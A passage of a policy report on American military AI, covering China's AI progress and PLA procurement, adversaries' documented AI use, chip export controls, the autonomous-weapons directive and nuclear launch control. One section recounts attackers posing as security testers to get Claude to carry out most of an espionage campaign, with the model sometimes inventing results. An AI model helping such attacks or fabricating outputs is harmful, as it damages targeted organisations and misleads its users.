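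Estimates in months are easier to interpret. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while the owners of closed models keep them on their own servers. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity, which matters more to intelligence agencies. Both compare open models with closed ones, so they are only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. They also leave out unreleased models, and the leading American labs have some that are stronger than their public ones.

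An American lead of three to seven months is little help to a military that needs two years to fund a new program. If the Pentagon takes much longer than China's military to start using a model, the lead could disappear before American troops benefit from it.

### What China's military buys and uses

Purchasing records give a more direct view of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identified 343 AI contracts among about 66,000 procurement records from 2020. The PLA's purchases included autonomous vehicles and software for intelligence analysis, maintenance and electronic warfare. The study estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the Pentagon.

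*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from the same center, examines 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The organizations that won the most contracts were state-owned defense firms and research institutes. But most of the 338 organizations with at least two contracts were newer or less traditional suppliers, which suggests that China, like the Pentagon, is drawing on its commercial technology sector.

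Both studies have the same limits. The PLA keeps its most sensitive purchases secret, so the public records probably overrepresent routine equipment. Researchers must also decide from short descriptions whether a product really involves AI, and suppliers have a reason to apply the label loosely. An award shows only that the PLA agreed to buy a product, which may arrive late, work badly or go unused.

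The PLA also seems to want to use newer language models. In October 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records and found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. This result is self-reported, and the speed doesn't show that the assessments were sound. The public record contains no PLA use of AI comparable to the American use of Maven in Iraq, Syria and Iran, partly because China has not been at war.

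### Documented use by four countries

China appears to be the only adversary the task force discussed by name in the chapter. The task force described no incident in which an adversary used AI, although some had already been made public. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that they had closed accounts belonging to hacking groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had used OpenAI's models to translate documents, debug code and draft deceptive emails. OpenAI judged that its models had given them only limited help beyond what ordinary tools offered.

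AI did much more in a Chinese case that Anthropic described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025, hackers posing as security testers used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a handful of decision points in each attack. Claude also sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. The use of Claude is well established because Anthropic could observe it in its own records. Anthropic attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", but published little evidence that outsiders could check.

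In the Russian case, outsiders could examine the software itself. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malware called LameHug, which requested commands from Qwen, a language model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran them to find and copy files. The team linked the malware to APT28, a unit of Russian military intelligence, with only moderate confidence. AI added little because a programmer could have written the same simple commands in advance.

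Russia and Iran have also used AI for propaganda. The Record (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind campaigns from both countries. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven fake journalists, but their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention. OpenAI can see what people ask its models to write, but it has less insight into who directs the campaigns or whether the propaganda changed anyone's mind.

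North Korea has mainly used AI to make money. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at large American companies under false identities, which earns the regime foreign currency. This kind of fraud began years before the workers used AI, but some of them apparently could not write code or professional English without Claude.

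AI played a smaller role in the October 2026 theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed the theft on North Korea. The thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

These cases support the task force's finding that adversaries have adopted AI and extend it to three countries besides China. But they mostly involve spying, fraud and propaganda, so they show less about AI in combat.

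### Export controls

The task force set aside export controls, one of the main reasons China might fall behind. Training advanced AI takes thousands of specialized chips, and the best come from American designers, chiefly Nvidia. The United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In July 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

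The omission also meant that the chapter described the PLA without covering the policy most relevant to it. *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022) identified 97 AI chips in public PLA purchasing records, nearly all of them designed by American companies. *Harnessed Lightning* found that only 8% of the PLA's known AI suppliers were on US export-control or sanctions lists. Members of Congress could have used such evidence to ask whether the controls covered the right companies.

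Nine days after the task force published its report, DeepSeek released V3, a powerful model trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 export controls, and the United States banned its sale to China in 2023. Opponents of the controls see DeepSeek's success as proof that they failed. Supporters argue that the first version was too loose, which fits the facts of V3 better, but China's continued progress since then suggests that even the tighter controls may delay it only for a limited time.

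The Trump administration has since loosened the controls on chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing sales to China of Nvidia's H200 case by case. The H200 is more powerful than the H800. Sellers must have the chips tested in the United States, and China can receive no more than half the volume sold to American customers. The rule kept the ban on selling Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips to China.

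The US government has begun to treat finished models as sensitive exports. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 were subject to export controls, even for foreigners inside the United States, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Officials feared that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence users could obtain them. Anthropic disabled the models worldwide while it consulted the department. A later version of Fable is now publicly available. In NSPM-11, Trump also told security agencies to help companies resist "malicious distillation attacks", which chip controls cannot prevent. In these attacks, a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers.

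On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own restrictions on exporting 23 AI technologies, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites and apps, and it offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. China evidently now thinks it has AI worth protecting, which was much less obvious when the task force was working.

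### Whether the threat is overstated

Some researchers think that talk of an AI race is itself a danger. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, argues that there is little evidence that China is driving to reach superintelligence first, and that American companies and officials use the supposed race to resist regulation. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, points out that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, but worries that fear of falling behind could lead militaries to field AI before it is safe. Analysts at Fudan, a leading Chinese university, argue that faster adoption of AI by the US military will probably push other countries to respond.

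A country can be dangerous without racing toward superintelligence. The PLA's purchases and the 2025 attack by Anthropic users involved AI that already exists, and cheap AI can do a lot of harm. A military that spends little on AI can still be a threat, because it can adapt models that private companies have already paid to develop.

Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different threats. The evidence that China wants military AI and uses AI for espionage is strong enough to justify better defenses and closer attention from Congress. But the evidence that the PLA is ahead in using AI on the battlefield is much too weak to justify cutting short the testing of American weapons.

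## Human judgment over weapons and nuclear launch

The task force asked Congress to keep overseeing Directive 3000.09, which contains the Pentagon's testing rules for weapons that choose their own targets, and any successor to it. It also supported human control over nuclear launch and international norms for military AI, such as the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department issued in November 2023. These positions matched US policy in December 2024. Since then, Trump has ordered a new directive and the United States has pulled back from some of the international efforts.

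### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). Michael Horowitz, the official who worked on the rewrite, told reporters that the Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. He called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" (Breaking Defense, 2023). According to an analysis in Lawfare, the substance changed little, but the new version made it clearer which weapons need extra review.

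The directive bans no type of weapon, despite many news reports to the contrary, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. It sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- A **semi-autonomous weapon** attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, time its own shot and steer itself to the target.
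- An **autonomous weapon** can select and attack targets on its own once activated.
- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon** also selects its own targets, but an operator can step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

An operator cannot make an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous by selecting a very broad group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a drone swarm is sent to attack a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones hunt for individual tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected.

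The same hardware can fall into any of the three categories. One example is the loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles an area and then dives onto a target. Anduril, an American defense company, makes one called the Altius that can recognize and track targets by itself. The company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision to attack, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in practice. The table shows how such a drone's category would change with the operator's role.

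| Operator's role | Category | Senior review before use in an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Selects or approves each target | Semi-autonomous | No, if the drone has no autonomous mode |
| Launches the drone, watches it select a target and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Launches the drone and leaves it to select and attack a target | Autonomous | Yes |

A drone does not change category just because it loses contact. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, another loitering munition, could keep chasing a target after the radio link failed, but a person had already chosen that target. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs senior review, and commanders need specific approval before using an exempt weapon in a way the exemptions do not cover. These rules matter because a software update or a change in orders could give a drone much more autonomy without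 changing its appearance, which would also make a treaty based on these categories hard to verify.

All weapons the directive covers, including semi-autonomous ones, must undergo realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. They must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or prompt an operator for more input. Testers must look for unexpected behavior and check that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's software. Later changes to the weapon require further tests.

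The directive gives much of this work to the Pentagon's office for operational testing. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A cut that large could weaken the safeguards even if the directive itself did not change.

Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They consider, among other things, the test plans or results, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and a legal review. Emil Michael,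 who held the research and engineering post in 2026, was therefore responsible for both spreading AI through the CDAO and vetting new autonomous weapons.

Besides semi-autonomous weapons, the exemptions cover some defensive systems that an operator supervises, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. These systems may target only objects, not people. Weapons that use nonlethal, nonphysical force against objects, such as jammers, are exempt too. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need.

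The directive has no rules for mines, cyber operations or systems that are not weapons. Software that only recommends targets, as Maven does, can therefore influence an attack without going through the directive's reviews. This is a large gap, because a person who approves a target may have little time to check the recommendation or the data behind it. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war with Iran that their records labeled a military facility, reportedly because the data was outdated. Whether or not AI contributed, human approval offers little protection when the information is wrong.

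The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, cover more than weapons. They require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. People must stay responsible for the AI they use, try to reduce unintended bias, understand how a system works, test it for clearly defined uses, and be able to shut it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The directive applies these principles to AI in weapons, but the principles give little guidance on how much a person must know or decide before an attack.

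### Human judgment and human control

The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Congressional Research Service explains that this calls for broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person does not have to steer the weapon or approve each shot. A commander might exercise this judgment before launch by studying the area, limiting where the weapon can go and deciding that the attack is lawful.

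Many campaigners and governments prefer the standard of "meaningful human control" to one of human judgment. They generally mean that a person should know enough about a particular attack, and have enough time and power, to direct or stop it. The two standards can overlap, since some supporters of human control would accept limits set in advance. But "control" usually suggests a closer connection between a person and each attack.

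Critics object that the Pentagon has never defined "appropriate." If officials can decide what the word means for each weapon, outsiders have no clear way to tell when those officials have broken the rule. "Meaningful human control" has the same weakness, Just Security notes, because governments have not agreed on what it means either.

The United States has defended the vagueness as deliberate. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, it argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. The crew of a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and the objects flying toward it are probably missiles, so the ship could be lost if a person had to approve every shot. A drone over a city may have much more time, but it could confuse civilians with soldiers and kill many of them if it followed the ship's rules.

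That is a good argument against one fixed rule, but it doesn't justify leaving "appropriate" undefined. The Pentagon could publish different requirements for missile defense, attacks on vehicles and attacks on people. It already does something similar when it exempts certain defensive systems from senior review.

Officials have also described the directive as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That phrase usually means that a person selects or approves every target. This may be true of current practice, but the directive includes a procedure for approving weapons that work without a person doing so.

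It isn't publicly known whether the United States has fielded a lethal autonomous weapon for offensive attacks. Senior officials have said the country might have to develop such weapons if its competitors do, and Russia may already have done so. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed a loitering munition called the V2U in February 2025 that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

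### Nuclear launch

The task force applied the phrase "meaningful human control" to nuclear launch. US policy did require human control, but the official wording was different and in one respect broader. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

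The word "informing" in the 2022 policy extends it to the warnings a president receives, as well as the launch itself. This matters because AI could influence a nuclear decision without making it. If software wrongly reported incoming missiles and nobody checked the warning before it reached the president, a human would still decide whether to launch, but based on a false warning.

The task force's phrase also appears in a 2023 bill by its co-chair Ted Lieu, fellow task force member Don Beyer, Republican Representative Ken Buck and Democratic Senator Ed Markey. The bill, which Congress did not pass, would have barred federal spending on the use of an autonomous system without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon or select targets for one.

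Congress included a weaker version of the 2023 bill's policy in the NDAA that President Biden signed on December 23, 2024, six days after the task force published its report. The provision states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action, but it omits the bill's funding ban.

On November 16, 2024, a month before the report, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was significant because China had not joined a similar commitment that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022. But it was also narrow, because Biden and Xi did not explain what human control requires, mention AI in early-warning systems or set up any way to check compliance.

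The legal position became less clear in June 2026, when Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and its "associated guidance" and issued NSPM-11 in the memorandum's place. That guidance appears to include a framework that prohibited agencies from using AI to remove humans from critical steps in nuclear decisions. NSPM-11's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, although its classified annex might. Removing the prohibition does not authorize AI to launch a nuclear weapon, and the statement in the NDAA remains law, but the change strengthens the case for Congress to pass a clear ban.

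### The order to revise the directive

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. In NSPM-11, the White House called for systems that people can monitor and correct and that respect the chain of command, but it did not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment." The Pentagon may still keep that standard, because the order to update the directive gave few details.

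In early December, it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had issued the update. A 2023 law requires it to notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so members could know about a revision before the public does.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected in a letter to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to deaths from friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then restrict American bases or flights. He also worried that an enemy could cause such an incident by manipulating a poorly tested weapon. He asked how the Pentagon would prevent this, whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and who was responsible for reducing civilian harm. He requested answers by June 26 but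 had not received a reply when NOTUS published its article the week after the letter.

Others were less worried about the deadline. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be outdated in six months and that lawmakers must also consider what adversaries are building. Horowitz was not especially concerned about the update either, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should write the central role of humans into law.

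Rounds's point supports frequent reviews of the directive, and Trump ordered them. Gallego is concerned about testing, which a faster policy review cannot replace. Commanders want weapons that work, as Horowitz suggested, but they may accept more risk during a war, when they need new weapons quickly.

### What Congress has done

Congress has gone beyond the task force's general advice to continue oversight. The NDAA signed in December 2024 requires an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The task force can't have prompted this requirement, since the House passed the bill before the task force published its findings. The following year's NDAA requires the Pentagon to notify Congress whenever it waives the directive's reviews. Both laws give Congress more information, but neither limits which weapons the Pentagon may approve.

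The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed stronger rules on June 10, 2026, in its draft NDAA for fiscal year 2027. Much of the language came from a bill by Democratic Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft would put the directive's review process into law and require autonomous weapons to:

- allow human supervision
- include ways for a person to intervene or stop an attack
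- have fail-safe mechanisms for returning to manual control
- give operators enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses in an incident repository. The repository could help one military service learn from another's mistakes, and the records of target selection would help investigators find out why a weapon hit the wrong target. But AI developers often cannot fully explain why a model reached a particular result, so a record of its "logic" might be incomplete.

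Liang describes these requirements as an attempt to explain what appropriate human judgment means, while NOTUS reported that the draft does not specify what that judgment would involve. Both descriptions are fair, because the draft lists features that a weapon must have but does not state how much a person must know before using it. The draft also leaves uncertain how the supervision rule would apply to a drone that loses its radio link. A strict reading could prevent the military from using autonomous weapons under heavy jamming, where they would be most useful. The committee probably did not intend that, since it also urged the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons.

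The committee proposed a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The ban would be firmer than the existing policy statement but narrower than the 2023 bill, which also covered selecting targets. Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill on June 2 to ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not include that ban.

The House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version on June 5. Under that version, the Pentagon would have to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive but would make more of the decisions itself. Liang wrote that the Senate's rules faced an uncertain path through Congress, and in early December it was still unclear whether the final NDAA would include them.

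### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While Congress considered these rules, Hegseth moved to increase the number of unmanned weapons. On September 30, 2026, he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would become the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston's *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (2026). It would combine drone programs now spread across the military. Most combatant commands direct operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare, but Hegseth also wants this one to have some of the powers of a military service, such as buying equipment.

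The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice to lead the Autonomous Warfare Command by January 7, 2027, and to have the command ready for initial operations by October 1, 2027. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes the November 30 memo that set these dates. Congress must authorize a new combatant command, but if it does not, the memo states that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has. The idea has some support in Congress, where the Senate committee's draft would create a similar command for robotics and autonomous systems.

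The command could help the Pentagon overcome its slow and divided purchasing. It could also make autonomous weapons safer if it set common standards for training and testing. But the memo describes its mission as rapidly building affordable unmanned systems and winning "the cost exchange," which means destroying an enemy's expensive weapons with cheaper ones.

Directive 3000.09 would apply to the new Autonomous Warfare Command, but it assigns duties for designing and testing weapons to the military services, defense agencies and Special Operations Command. If the new command develops weapons itself, the revised directive should assign it the same duties. Congress could make this a condition of authorizing the command.

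### The Political Declaration and UN talks

The task force's support for international norms has fared worse. The Political Declaration commits countries to measures such as legal reviews, testing, training and ways to shut down a system that behaves unexpectedly, but it is not a treaty and has no means of enforcement. An early version from February 2023 also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States removed that passage before issuing the final text.

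By November 27, 2024, 58 countries had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Russia. The declaration may help allies fight together under similar rules, but it puts little pressure on the countries that most concern the task force.

The Trump administration has shown less interest in such agreements. In NSPM-11, Trump told the State Department to work with allies on threats from foreign AI but did not mention the declaration. In February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign a statement of principles at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed. The United States, unlike China, had endorsed the statement from the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024.

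The United States has taken part in UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons since 2014. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations want a ban, but the United States opposes one, arguing that automated targeting could make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. The talks operate by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority, the United States supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but voted against another in late 2025.

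In 2023 the UN secretary-general called for a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit weapons that operate without human control. Just Security reported in July 2026 that countries still disagreed about how to define a lethal autonomous weapon. The United States could help with the definition even while it opposes a ban, because negotiators can already work from the categories in Defense Department Directive 3000.09.
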